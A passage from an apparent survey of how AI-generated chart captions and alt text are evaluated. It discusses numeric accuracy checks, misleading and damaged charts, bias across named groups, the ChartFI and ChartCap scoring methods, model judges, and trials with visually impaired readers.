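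That result depends heavily on the prompt. Few charts show who is affected by their data or what decisions depend on it, so a model asked for this information has to go beyond the chart or leave the section nearly empty. A request for ordinary alt text would probably produce much less speculation, but the result still shows what happens when a developer asks for Level 4 content. The labels could let blind readers skip that content, but no blind or low-vision reader took part in the study, so whether they would find such labels useful is unknown.

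Telling the models that material had been withheld didn't make them consistently more cautious. Strangely, all three then rated their evidence as more complete. GPT-5.4's average rating rose from 1.83 to 2.86, although it had the same image in both cases.

### How a program matches numbers

Eliza and Rahman also checked the numbers in claims labelled DIRECT. They could do this for 76 charts that came with machine-readable data. A number y in a description counted as correct if it was close enough to a reference value x:

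|y − x| ≤ max(0.5, 0.02|x|)

The allowance is 2% of the reference value or 0.5, whichever is larger. For the museum's 48,000 visitors in 2023, the allowance is 960, so 47,200 would pass and 47,000 would fail.

With all four conditions combined, 3,264 of 4,210 numbers (77.5%) matched under this rule. The match rate was 79.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 79.0% for GPT-5.4 and 71.3% for Llama 4 Scout.

The matches aren't all correct, and the remaining 22.5% aren't all errors. "Attendance was 61,000 in 2023" would pass because 61,000 is in the table, though it belongs to 2022. On a chart of proportions between 0 and 1, almost any value would pass because the allowance is 0.5. The true average of 55,000 would fail if the model labelled it DIRECT, because no cell in the table holds that number. A reasonable approximation such as "more than 70,000 in 2024" would also fail.

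Comparisons between conditions are more informative because these flaws affect both. The table gives the average change in numeric agreement in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. If an interval includes zero, the direction of the change is uncertain.

| Change | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the other material to the image | +4.5 (0.1 to 9.2) | +1.7 (−3.8 to 6.9) | +6.6 (1.1 to 12.3) |
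| Adding the image to the other material | +0.4 (−3.9 to 4.7) | −4.8 (−9.0 to −1.1) | −0.2 (−4.9 to 4.9) |
| Saying that material was withheld | −1.2 (−4.5 to 2.4) | +1.8 (−1.1 to 4.9) | +1.3 (−2.9 to 5.4) |

The other material helped two of the three models slightly. Once a model had that material, adding the image didn't consistently make its numbers more accurate, and Gemini's became slightly less accurate. The test covers only numbers, so it doesn't show whether the image helped in other ways. The study also can't separate the effect of a data table from that of a human-written caption, because the charts came with different combinations.

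A correct caption can look wrong when checked against a chart's source table. One scatterplot compares penguins' flipper length with their body mass. Its source table has 344 rows, but two lack a measurement, so the plot has 342 points. GPT-5.4, given the image and the other material, reported 342 penguins: 151 Adelie, 68 Chinstrap and 123 Gentoo. Gemini gave the same counts without the image. Anyone counting rows in the table would get 152 Adelie and 124 Gentoo penguins and might mark both descriptions wrong.

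A check with a 2% tolerance would accept a difference this small, but an exact check would not. Charts often leave out far more than two rows, or plot averages instead of individual values. An auditor who has only the source table needs to know how the charting software changed the data before judging the caption.

### Blurred, distorted and incomplete charts

Most audits use clean images, but readers may have a repeatedly compressed screenshot or a photograph of a printed page. In *Losing the Plot*, Shin, Sampson and colleagues (2025) damaged 100 charts in various ways and asked models to find the false statement in a list about each chart. Like captioning, this task requires comparing text with a chart. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 100.

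| Image | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70 | 76 | 88 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 61 | 75 | 85 |
| Strong motion blur | 49 | 45 | 77 |
| Important parts covered | 60 | 65 | 76 |

Compression did little to reduce the accuracy of Claude and Gemini. Covering important parts, such as labels, reduced each model's number of correct answers by at least ten, even though the covered area was at most 7% of the image.

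A model could avoid misleading anyone by reporting that it can't read the chart. With strong motion blur, Claude produced a complaint about the image or a request for clarification in 25 cases, GPT-4o in six and Gemini in none. Complaints were rare for damage other than blur. For three other categories of strong damage, the published results for Claude and Gemini are identical, including the number of complaints. This may be a copying error, so the exact figures need some caution.

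A clear image can also mislead. If the museum chart's vertical axis is upside down, the line falls as attendance rises. In *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) made 800 pairs of charts to test models on misleading designs. Both charts in a pair showed the same data, but one had a misleading feature, such as a cut-off axis, a tilted 3D pie or confusing colours. Models answered a question about each chart on a seven-point scale, for example from "strong decrease" to "strong increase".

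For each pair, G is the right answer, O is the model's answer for the ordinary chart and M its answer for the misleading one. The Deception Score is the average over all pairs of:

|M − G| − |O − G|

Each pair's score is the error on the upside-down chart minus the error on the ordinary one, so that a model isn't penalised twice for reading charts badly in general. If the right answer is 6 (a moderate increase) and the model answers 6 for the ordinary chart but 2 for the upside-down one, the score is 4.

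Among the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest average at 0.10. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.42, GPT-4o 0.50 and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B 0.64. Upside-down axes hurt accuracy the most. GPT-4o scored 1.97 on them, and its average would have been about 0.29 without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.18 on them, so not all models have this problem.

Mahbub and colleagues then had each model write out the chart's data and axis settings before answering. This cut GPT-4o's average to 0.26 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 0.02, but two weaker models got slightly worse because they extracted the data badly. GPT-4o still scored 1.35 on charts with upside-down axes. A captioning system that receives the original data table could avoid these errors, but it would still have to warn readers that the chart itself gives a different impression.

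Models also make things up when a request assumes something that isn't in the chart. *CHARTHAL* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,062 questions about charts from scientific papers. Some are answerable, while others ask about missing information or rest on a false premise, such as asking why a museum's attendance fell in 2022 when the chart shows no fall. GPT-5 avoided unsupported answers on about 70% of the answerable questions, but on only 29% of those about missing information and under 20% of those with a false premise. Letting it reason for longer made almost no difference.

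A captioning prompt can therefore cause errors. If it asks for the title, the source and the reason for the trend, the model may invent any that are missing. *ChartCap* guards against this with its "not specified" rule.

### Same chart, different group

A caption can report every number correctly and still treat people unfairly. In *Same Chart, Different Story*, Rahman, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a chart of youth unemployment and changed only the group named in the prompt. GPT-4o described the fall after 2007 as "substantial improvement" when the prompt named White youth, but said the same line showed a "lack of meaningful progress" when it named Black youth.

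Both descriptions would pass an audit of values and directions. They differ in the judgement that Level 3 sentences require, and a blind reader who hears only one description cannot notice the difference.

Rahman and colleagues tested 12 models on 820 charts, swapping pairs of groups that differed in race, income, age, religion, immigration status or gender. They masked the group names in each pair of answers and measured how much the remaining text differed in meaning, with 0 for no difference. For race, the average difference was 0.21 for GPT-5, 0.16 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.02 for Claude 4 Sonnet. But Claude's average for religion was 0.25, the highest of any model.

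This measure also counts harmless rewording. A model can phrase two answers to the same prompt differently, so an average of 0.21 doesn't show how much of the difference was unfair. The unemployment example is more convincing than the averages, but it is only one case.

In another test, the models had to say which of two groups a chart was about, or decline to answer. None of the charts contained evidence for either group, so declining was always right. GPT-5 chose "citizen" over "immigrant" for 80% of charts and declined for 1.5%. GPT-4o chose the low-income group for 87% of charts with bad news and 59% of those with good news. A captioning model that guesses like this could write captions that name a group the chart never mentions.

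The team reduced the differences by hiding the group's name while the model extracted facts from the chart, then having it write about both groups from the same facts. For race, the average difference fell from 0.15 to 0.06 for GPT-4o and from 0.16 to 0.04 for Gemini 3 Flash. Some of this reduction was bound to happen because the team had the model write the two texts together and told it to keep their structure the same. Hiding the name during extraction could still be useful in a captioning system, and it wouldn't require a second text.

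### Results on newer models

Since these audits, models have become much better at reading difficult charts. Surge AI's *Chartography* tests them on specialised graphics, such as survival curves in medicine and candlestick charts in finance. GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model in the July 2026 audit, scores 29.6%, while GPT-6 Astra scores 71%, Gemini 4 Argon 71.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%.

Models already scored well on more familiar kinds of chart. Mercor reports that GPT-5.4 scores 93.4% on CharXiv, a public set of questions about charts from research papers, but 82.7% on Mercor's own extended version. The new questions may be harder, or some of the public ones may have been in models' training data.

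Both tests use fixed questions, whereas the choice and number of claims in a caption depend on the model. Nobody appears to have published a claim-by-claim audit of chart captions from GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Opus 5.5.

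## Scores that weigh what a caption says

An audit that counts correct claims gives each one equal weight. A caption gets as much credit for stating the museum chart's axis range as for reporting the dip in 2023, and there is no penalty for leaving out the dip. Newer scores are meant to measure how much useful content a caption has as well as how accurate it is. Their designers have to decide what is useful, which depends partly on whether the reader can see the chart.

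*ChartFI*, published in May 2026, is a benchmark that has 896 charts with reference descriptions and uses four scores. One score measures accuracy, and the other three measure what a description offers the reader.

### Charts and references from research papers

The *ChartFI* team started with papers posted to an online preprint repository between January 2024 and February 2026. They kept the 54,335 papers that leading conferences and journals had accepted. These contained 302,977 figures. A vision-language model picked out the data charts and rejected those with one simple pattern, such as several lines that all rise. Three of the researchers then checked the remaining charts by hand and kept 1,530.

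AI models wrote most of the reference text. GPT-5.2 described each chart from its image at Levels 1 to 3. Gemini 3 Pro then rewrote the description using the paper's passages about the chart, to stress the main findings and explain their causes (Level 4). The researchers checked every description against the chart and the paper, corrected wrong values and removed claims they couldn't verify. The manual work took about 182 hours.

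The charts are difficult and rather specialised. Of the 896 images, 608 contain more than one chart, and 714 come from computer science. Heatmaps, which show values as shades in a grid, are the most common type. A blind reader who mostly encounters charts in the news would rarely come across charts like these. The reference captions average 241 words, slightly more than ChartCap's captions.

### Faithfulness, Coverage and Acuity

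*ChartFI* scores a description by its "insights", which are single statements such as a value, a comparison or a trend. The accuracy score is the share of them that are true:

Faithfulness = 1 − (false insights ÷ all insights)

A caption with 20 insights, one of them false, scores 0.95. A model judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finds the errors by comparing the whole description with the chart image.

The team chose this method, direct judging, after comparing it with three others on 16 descriptions with 938 points to check. The alternatives split the text into insights first, tested it with computer code, or did both. Direct judging found 88% of the errors, while the method that did both found 73%. Splitting the text sometimes dropped the detail that was wrong. For example, when "significantly increase" became "increases", the checker could no longer detect that the description had overstated a small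 increase.

Coverage measures how many insights the caption shares with the reference. At Levels 1 and 4, a program compares the sentences' embeddings. At Levels 2 and 3, it turns each insight into a record with separate fields, such as the quantity (attendance), the part of the data (2022 to 2023) and what happened (a decrease). It then adds up the weights of the fields that agree, and two records can count as the same insight if the total reaches 0.7. If N insights match:

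Precision = N ÷ insights in the caption

Recall = N ÷ insights in the reference

Coverage = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference has ten insights, the caption has eight, and four match. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.4 and Coverage is 0.44.

Coverage handles rewording much better than BLEU. For example, it can match "2024 had the highest attendance" with "2024 ranks first". But the field that includes a trend's direction has a weight of only 0.3. By the published formula, a caption that reverses the trend and gets every other field right still reaches 0.7. Coverage can therefore credit a false statement, and the Faithfulness score is needed to detect the error. Like BLEU, Coverage penalises true content that the reference lacks.

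Acuity is meant to capture whether a description explains what the chart means. Gemini 3.1 Pro gives up to five ratings from 1 to 5:

- whether the specialist knowledge in the text is accurate and relevant
- whether that knowledge helps explain the chart
- whether the text gives priority to the most important findings
- whether it explains their causes
- whether it draws several variables together, if the chart has several

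Acuity = sum of the ratings that apply ÷ number of ratings that apply

A caption saying that the museum's attendance fell because its main hall was closed could earn a higher rating for causes, though that rating also depends on whether the text separates supported explanations from speculation. The CHOCOLATE audit would count the same clause as an error.

### Weights for the four levels

The fourth score, Informativeness, weights each insight by its level and takes the average. The base weights, b, are 1 for Level 1, 6 for Level 2, and 7 each for Levels 3 and 4. *ChartFI* reports that these values were chosen through experiments with many chart types and description styles.

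The program then adjusts the weights to the chart. If p is the share of the reference's insights at a given level, the final weight, w, for that level is:

w = b × e^p ÷ (the sum of b × e^p over all four levels)

Levels that take up more of the reference therefore count somewhat more. Two captions for the museum chart, each with six statements, illustrate the effect.

| Level | Two statements at this level | Caption |
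|---|---|---|
| 1 | This is a line chart of yearly museum visitors. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 80,000. | A |
| 2 | Attendance was lowest in 2020, at 40,000. It was highest in 2024, at 74,000. | A and B |
| 3 | Attendance climbed over the period. A sharp dip in 2023 broke the rise. | A and B |
| 4 | The museum closed its main hall for repairs in 2023. The new hall brought the crowds back. | B |

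Suppose 20% of the reference's insights are at Level 1, 40% at Level 2, 30% at Level 3 and 10% at Level 4.

| Level | b | p | b × e^p | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.4 | 8.95 | 0.327 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.3 | 9.45 | 0.345 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 7.74 | 0.283 |

Each caption has the same number of statements at each of its three levels, so its score is the average of those levels' weights. Caption A scores (0.045 + 0.327 + 0.345) ÷ 3 = 0.239. Caption B scores (0.327 + 0.345 + 0.283) ÷ 3 = 0.318.

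Caption B scores higher even though it doesn't identify the chart as a line chart or state what its axes cover. Adding one sentence with the chart type would lower its score from 0.318 to 0.279. A caption containing only "Attendance climbed over the period" would score 0.345, higher than both, because an average gives no credit for additional content. Measuring coverage would show how much that caption leaves out, but it wouldn't remove the penalty on the opening sentence.

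The adjustment for the reference can't undo it either. Even if every insight in the reference were at Level 1, that level's adjusted weight, b × e^p, would rise only to 2.72, well below Level 2's base weight of 6.

### Why construction counts for so little

*ChartFI* discounts Level 1 because it assumes that the reader can see the chart. It argues that charts show values and positions well, so text should supply synthesis, interpretation and context. When a description repeats the axis labels or the colours, readers look back and forth to match the words to the picture, which takes effort and gives them nothing new. Psychologists call this the split-attention effect.

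That argument is sensible for a caption printed beside a chart, but it doesn't work for alt text, because an axis range that is redundant beside the chart may be a blind reader's only indication of the chart's scale. Yet *ChartFI* gives accessibility as the first reason chart descriptions matter.

To illustrate, we chose base weights of 6, 7, 7 and 1 for a reader who wants to know how the chart is built and doesn't want the writer's interpretation. These weights are not based on *ChartFI* or any study of readers. With the same reference, the final weights become 0.259, 0.369, 0.334 and 0.039. Caption A now scores 0.320 and caption B 0.247, so their order reverses even though neither caption has changed.

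*ChartFI* also says that earlier studies found both sighted and visually impaired readers to prefer descriptions with "contextual and semantic information", citing VisText and the 2021 study that introduced the four levels. But blind readers in the 2021 study ranked contextual content (Level 4) among the least useful, and VisText left that level out. The statement is fair if it means that both groups want more than a list of axes, but it is wrong about blind readers' preference for context.

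The base weights don't match either group's rankings especially well. The main error for blind readers is the weight of 7 for Level 4, which they ranked low, along with Level 1 when it came alone. The weight of 6 for Level 2 looks too high for sighted readers, who often ranked it second from the bottom. *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* instead used its rankings to suggest higher-level content in descriptions meant mainly for sighted readers, and a choice of levels to combine in those meant for blind readers.

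A benchmark could follow that advice with little extra work. The program has already sorted every insight by level, so developers could publish the number of true insights at each level and let others apply weights that suit their readers.

### What seven models scored

The *ChartFI* team asked each model for one paragraph of at least 150 words, because without a minimum the models wrote less than the team wanted. For comparison, the table includes BLEURT, the similarity score trained on human ratings. Higher scores are better in every column.

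| Model | BLEURT | Faithfulness | Coverage | Informativeness | Acuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.483 | 0.950 | 0.336 | 0.319 | 3.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.434 | 0.947 | 0.315 | 0.276 | 3.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.487 | 0.871 | 0.304 | 0.303 | 2.89 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | −0.480 | 0.864 | 0.306 | 0.285 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.485 | 0.859 | 0.290 | 0.275 | 2.82 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | −0.476 | 0.813 | 0.246 | 0.267 | 1.76 |
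| Llama 4 Scout | −0.475 | 0.735 | 0.254 | 0.306 | 2.18 |

Llama 4 Scout ranks second on BLEURT and GPT-5.4 ranks fifth. But at the Faithfulness rates in the table, a caption with 20 insights would contain about five errors from Llama and about one from GPT-5.4. Six of the models have BLEURT scores within 0.013 of each other, so their order means very little.

BLEU does much better here than its critics would lead one to expect. It ranks the seven models in the same order as Faithfulness, from 0.073 for GPT-5.4 down to 0.045 for Llama. But it still can't detect errors in a single caption. The rankings probably match because weaker models write text that is both less accurate and less like the references.

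The informativeness score gives a false trend the same weight as a true one, so Llama ranks second despite having the most errors. Gemini 3 Flash ranks fifth, although it is almost as accurate as GPT-5.4. The weights for Levels 2 to 4 are fairly close together, so a low score mostly means that a model wrote a lot about the chart's construction. A developer choosing a model for alt text might reasonably prefer Gemini because it says more about construction, even though this lowered its score.

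All seven models did poorly at explaining causes, with Gemini 3 Flash rated highest at 2.54 out of 5. The prompt didn't ask for causes, and most charts don't contain them, so a model could earn a better rating only by adding background knowledge about the subject. *ChartFI* treats the poor explanations as a weakness to fix, but in alt text it may sometimes be better to leave out causes the chart doesn't show.

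The models made familiar errors, such as matching colours to the wrong categories and misreading bar heights when the values weren't printed, so their captions gave wrong trends and maximums. They also tended to stress whatever stood out visually, such as the darkest cell in a heatmap, whether or not it mattered to the paper's argument.

### How closely experts agreed

To test the four scores, the *ChartFI* team had six experts rate 80 of the models' descriptions on five-point scales. Each description went to one expert who knew its field. The table compares the experts' ratings with the automatic scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when both rank the descriptions in the same order and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

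| Score | Automatic score and expert | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.809 | 0.857 |
| Coverage | 0.785 | 0.800 |
| Informativeness | 0.786 | 0.800 |
| Acuity | 0.858 | 0.829 |

These high correlations are good evidence that the Faithfulness score works, because whether an insight is false doesn't depend much on the reader. They are weaker evidence for the Informativeness score. The team first explained the criteria to the experts and went through examples with them until they shared an understanding of the scale, so the experts were applying the same idea of a good description as the formula, including its assumption that the reader can see the chart. Their agreement shows that the program applies that idea consistently, but not that a blind reader would share it. The team reports no blind or low-vision participants.

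The figures for pairs of experts come from only two pairs, each of which rated six descriptions, so a single change of order can move the correlation noticeably. Acuity's apparent lead over the second expert is too small to mean anything.

Another check used reference descriptions written by the charts' creators. The team contacted the creators of 441 charts and received 49 descriptions, 43 of them usable. The creators wrote more about chart construction than the benchmark's references did and emphasized the advantages of their own methods. The models' Coverage scores fell overall, but the two Qwen models did comparatively well because they matched much of the creators' Level 1 content. Experts writing freely about their own charts thus included more of the content that Informativeness discounts. They may have been describing the picture in the order they saw it, but the result makes a base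 weight of 1 look low even for sighted readers.

### Redrawing the chart from the caption

The Visual Consistency Score from *ChartCap* avoids both level weights and reference texts. It rests on the idea that a good caption should let someone redraw the chart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turns the caption into plotting code, and if the code crashes, Claude receives the error message and tries again. The finished code draws a new chart. An image model called SigLIP2 then converts both charts into embeddings, and a program measures how similar they are. For N charts:

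Visual Consistency Score = (1 ÷ N) × the sum of the similarities between each original chart and its redrawn version

A companion measure, OCRScore, compares the words and numbers printed on the two charts.

*ChartCap* checked the score against the judgments of crowd workers, who saw a chart with two captions and chose the better one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each automatic score favoured the same caption as the workers. Random guessing would match the workers' choice about 50% of the time.

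| Score | More informative | More accurate | Fewer unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Consistency Score | 79.3 | 77.0 | 77.3 |
| METEOR | 70.3 | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| BERTScore | 68.7 | 67.0 | 68.3 |
| BLEU | 60.5 | 59.5 | 59.8 |
| ROUGE | 55.3 | 55.7 | 57.0 |

This is a clear improvement on the similarity scores, though it still differs from people's judgments on more than a fifth of the pairs. The workers could all see the charts, and the question about information was whether the caption described both the chart's structure and its main insights. A caption must also describe both for a program to redraw the chart from it.

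The translation into code seems reliable. The team inspected 100 captions from its best model and found that the code reproduced the content of 99. The code also reproduced the content of 96 out of 100 sparse captions from the weakest model. In the other four, Claude had invented data to fill the gaps.

The comparison of images is less sensitive. The team corrected the errors in 100 captions by hand to see how much the score would rise. Correcting an invented axis raised it by 6.1%, and adding a missing data series raised it by 4.7%. Correcting a wrong maximum or minimum raised it by only 1.3%, although that was the most common error, found in a fifth of the captions. On the museum chart, a peak of 64,000 instead of 74,000 would move one point down slightly, so the two pictures would look much the same, but someone listening to the caption would have the wrong number.

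In one of the paper's examples, a chart shows British poultry prices rising from about £3.20 a kilogram in 2005 to £4.70 in 2013, then falling to £4.30 in 2015. A person's caption said only that the price had increased, and the chart redrawn from it showed a simple rise. The small model trained on ChartCap described the peak and the fall with figures. The redrawn chart's similarity to the original was 0.9395 for the person's caption and 0.9424 for the model's. The fuller caption scored higher, but the difference hardly reflects what the shorter one left out.

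*ChartFI* objects that redrawing requires fine details that real descriptions rarely contain, since people usually summarise. The objection holds for sighted readers, because a caption that picks out the one important pattern in a crowded chart will score badly even if it serves them well. It is weaker for blind readers, many of whom want the chart type, the axis range and the figures behind a trend. Caption A would probably score higher than caption B on this measure, though it scores lower on Informativeness.

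But a caption can score well here without being pleasant or even easy to listen to. A program could redraw the museum chart almost perfectly from a caption that listed its five values and axis settings but never mentioned a rise or a dip. The listener would have to work out the trend. Length also doesn't affect the score, and mentioning colours raises it, though some listeners find them distracting.

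### Models as judges

Faithfulness and Acuity both rely on a model's judgment, and developers increasingly use models to judge captions. In *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested 13 small open models as judges. The models had two to nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so a company could run one on its own computers without sending private charts to anyone else.

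The judges saw pairs of answers by Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. The answers were either captions for VisText charts or replies to open questions about other charts. The judges picked the better answer or declared a tie, using criteria such as factual correctness and informativeness. In a second task, they rated single answers from 1 to 5. The team compared the results with about 100,000 judgements by two larger models, GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B.

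The table shows some of the judges' average agreement with the two larger models on pairs of VisText captions. The position figure reflects how often a judge changed its choice when the two answers swapped places, and the length figure reflects how far its wrong choices favoured the longer answer. Both bias figures are averages across all the tasks, and lower is better.

| Judge | Agreement, Level 1 captions | Agreement, Level 2 and 3 captions | Position bias | Length bias |
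|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 79.1% | 77.1% | 39.6% | 76.4% |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 72.0% | 75.6% | 35.9% | 24.5% |
| XGen-MM-3.8B | 75.4% | 70.7% | 79.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 57.6% | 70.0% | 35.8% | 21.5% |
| Idefics-9B | 20.9% | 24.3% | not tested | not tested |
| ChartGemma-3B | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

LLaVA-Critic-7B, the judge with the highest agreement, also had the strongest length bias, so it might well choose a 231-word caption in the style of ChartCap over a four-sentence one for its length alone. XGen-MM's preferences often depended on which caption came first, so a developer would need to run each comparison in both orders and discard the results that changed. ChartGemma, a model trained specifically on charts, scored zero because it didn't follow the instructions or return its verdicts in the required format.

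On Level 2 and 3 captions, LLaVA-Critic-7B agreed with LLaVA-Critic-70B 85.1% of the time but with GPT-4o only 69.0%, a difference between the two larger models that the averages don't show. Some of LLaVA-Critic-7B's apparent skill may therefore reflect its similarity to a model from the same family.

Agreement with GPT-4o is useful only if GPT-4o agrees with people. To check this, Laskar and colleagues had two of the paper's authors rate 100 of the answers. Their ratings differed from GPT-4o's by 0.93 points on average and from LLaVA-Critic-70B's by 0.81. The paper calls this a high correlation, which overstates the agreement for a five-point scale. If an expert's ratings were spread evenly from 1 to 5, a judge that always answered 3 would be off by only 1.2 points on average. Both raters were specialists in language and vision software, so the check doesn't show how the judges compare with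 ordinary readers, sighted or blind.

How a developer words the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In a follow-up, *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) asked judges to assess factual correctness and informativeness in one prompt, which would save time and money. On pairs of answers to chart questions, LLaVA-Critic-7B's agreement dropped from 77% to zero because it couldn't follow the combined instructions. Qwen2-VL-7B's agreement slipped only from 73% to 71% on informativeness but fell from 60% to 10% on factual correctness.

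The team also trained a two-billion-parameter judge, ChartJudge-2B, on verdicts by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Training raised its agreement on VisText's Level 2 and 3 captions from 3% to 52%, but also raised its average bias from 63.5% to 79.5%.

These judges are small, old models, and one like Gemini 3.1 Pro is far more capable. *ChartFI* had GPT-5.4 repeat the Acuity ratings to check Gemini's. The two models' ratings correlated more strongly with each other (0.908) than with the experts' ratings (0.858 for Gemini and 0.784 for GPT-5.4). A second model is therefore a weak substitute for a second person, because the two models may share blind spots.

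*AnnoBench* (2026) found a possible weakness of this kind in a related task, adding notes to charts. When the note-writing model received richer text descriptions of a chart, human raters judged its notes moderately more precise and relevant, but model judges gave much the same scores at every level of description. If model judges behave similarly with captions, they could miss the differences in content that the four levels describe.

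None of these tests of model judges used ratings from blind readers, but Vannini and colleagues, in their study of Swiss news charts, compared a model's ratings with those of five visually impaired people.

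## Trials of generated descriptions

Few studies have asked visually impaired people to rate model-written chart descriptions. Other studies rely on a single blind expert, or on sighted people standing in for blind readers. The choice of rater limits what a trial can find. Blind readers can tell whether a description is easy to follow, but checking it against the chart usually takes a sighted rater, who may not notice what makes it hard to listen to.

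### News charts and five visually impaired readers

The *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* supplied 168 charts, of which 150 were line, bar or stacked bar charts. Vannini and colleagues, who published their study in June 2026, called a chart simple if its data had one column of values and complex if it had more, as a chart with several lines does. They gave every alt text the same four parts. For the museum chart, the result might look like this:

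| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Line chart. Title: Museum visitors, 2020 to 2024. Horizontal axis: years. Vertical axis: visitors, 0 to 80,000. |
| Overview | Attendance rose over the period but fell in 2023. |
| Long description | Attendance rose from 40,000 in 2020 to about 60,000 in 2022. It fell to just under 50,000 in 2023, then rose to nearly 75,000 in 2024. |
| Data table | The five years and their exact figures |

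The metadata and the overview make up the short description.

The team wrote German reference texts for 41 of the charts, starting from drafts made with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One researcher tried to redraw the charts from the texts alone, to check that nothing essential was missing. A specialist in plain German then helped make the wording neutral and readable. Finally, five visually impaired people assessed how well the texts helped them picture the charts.

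In response to the readers' comments, the team cut the metadata from flowing sentences to technical labels and moved the overview from the start of the long description to the end of the short one. They also put the long descriptions in chronological order, with rounded figures if the reader also had a data table and exact figures if not. The readers also wanted the same basic structure for every chart and access to the same information as sighted people.

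The team used 14 of the 41 reference texts as examples in its prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which left 27 for testing. It wrote six prompts, one for each combination of chart type and complexity. All six set word limits and banned causal explanations, which excludes much of Level 4. Gemini could describe trends only with the German verbs for "rise" and "fall", not more dramatic ones such as *einbrechen* ("slump"). It also had to write "minus" as a word, since a screen reader may misread the symbol.

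In the trial, Gemini described 12 charts, two for each combination of type and complexity. Five visually impaired people each rated all 12 descriptions for clarity, conciseness, neutrality and "perceived completeness", meaning whether the description seemed to cover everything important.

The readers didn't rate the reference texts, because readers' comments had shaped them. This was sensible, but it left the trial with no human-written descriptions for comparison, so Gemini's high ratings don't show that it matched a human writer. The ratings are still somewhat circular, because the same comments had shaped the style rules in the prompts. The raters were probably the people who had made those comments, since the paper mentions only five visually impaired participants.

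### What raised and lowered the readers' ratings

The readers rated Gemini's descriptions highly on all four criteria, though their ratings varied most on clarity. They preferred simple terms, an explicit structure and trends described in sequence. They marked texts down for specialist terms, ambiguous references and wording that a screen reader handled badly. They also marked some descriptions down for relying on the reader being able to look back at the chart. An invented example is "The second line follows the same pattern", which makes sense only to someone who can see the lines or remember their order.

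The readers minded length less than repetition, long lists and too many numbers, which they found mentally tiring. They tolerated a longer description if it seemed informative, while a very short one sometimes made them worry that context was missing.

A description seemed complete to the readers when it gave a coherent picture, even without every detail, but not if it lacked a start or end value or a date. The readers also wanted to be told explicitly when things were unrelated. A sighted reader can see that two lines are unrelated, but if the description doesn't mention it, a listener can't know whether the writer checked.

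Readers' complaints about neutrality were mostly about structure. For example, repeatedly mentioning the same two parties or countries together could imply a connection between them even if every word was neutral, so banning dramatic verbs doesn't prevent the problem.

### Where the readers and the model judge differed

OpenAI's o4-mini rated the descriptions on the same four criteria. Its median ratings were close to the readers' for clarity and perceived completeness. It gave lower ratings for conciseness, where the two differed most, and for neutrality, where it sometimes penalised wording that readers considered neutral in descriptions of complex charts. Trimming descriptions until o4-mini rated them as concise might remove details that readers were happy to hear.

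Vannini and colleagues call the agreement encouraging and suggest that a model judge could be useful for rating clarity and perceived completeness. This slightly overstates the results. Two sets of ratings can have the same median even if they differ on every text, and when nearly all the ratings are high, the medians will almost inevitably be close. A developer needs to know whether the judge identifies the descriptions that readers find unclear, and comparing medians doesn't test that.

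Only o4-mini rated factual correctness and actual completeness, because both require access to the chart or its data. A description with the wrong figure for 2023 could therefore have received top marks from all five readers. The paper doesn't report how many of the 12 descriptions contained errors.

### Templates for the metadata and a model for the overview

When Gemini described the same chart ten times, its metadata barely changed, but its overviews and long descriptions varied much more, particularly for complex charts, and differed more in meaning from the reference texts. Gemini also tended to write more than the human writers had, mostly about complex charts.

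Vannini and colleagues therefore recommend templates for the metadata. The chart type, title and axis ranges are already in the newspaper's files, so a program can copy them and remove the remaining variation. They would keep the model for the overview and long description, because these require deciding which trend matters and putting it into words, and they see no fixed rule that could do this.

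The recommendation follows more from the consistency results than from the readers' ratings, because the readers never compared a template with a model. It does fit their request for a uniform structure and for metadata as labels. But "no fixed rule" is too strong for simple charts, since MatplotAlt's rules could write a rough overview of the museum chart. Rules have more trouble with charts whose important patterns nobody has catalogued.

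### Text for a chart that most readers don't know

No one had catalogued the patterns in UpSet plots until McNutt and colleagues did. An UpSet plot shows how groups overlap, as a Venn diagram does, but works with more than three groups. One of the study's examples covers 4,340 COVID-19 cases and six symptoms. The plot has a column for each symptom and a row for each combination of symptoms. Filled dots in a row mark the symptoms in that combination, and a bar beside the row shows how many people had exactly those symptoms. Bars above the columns show how many people had each symptom, alone or with others.

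Six symptoms can combine in 64 ways, including no symptoms, and 32 of these combinations occurred in the data. In the most common combination, 281 people had only fatigue and loss of smell. Fatigue, with or without other symptoms, affected 1,531 people. Readers have to distinguish the number of people with an exact combination from the total with a given symptom, which isn't easy even with the plot in view.

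The team studied 80 UpSet plots from 41 published papers to find out what a description should mention, then wrote rules for patterns such as whether the groups were similar in size and how quickly the bars got shorter. A blind co-author commented on the texts throughout. At his suggestion, for example, the team dealt with long technical labels that were hard to follow when a screen reader read them aloud.

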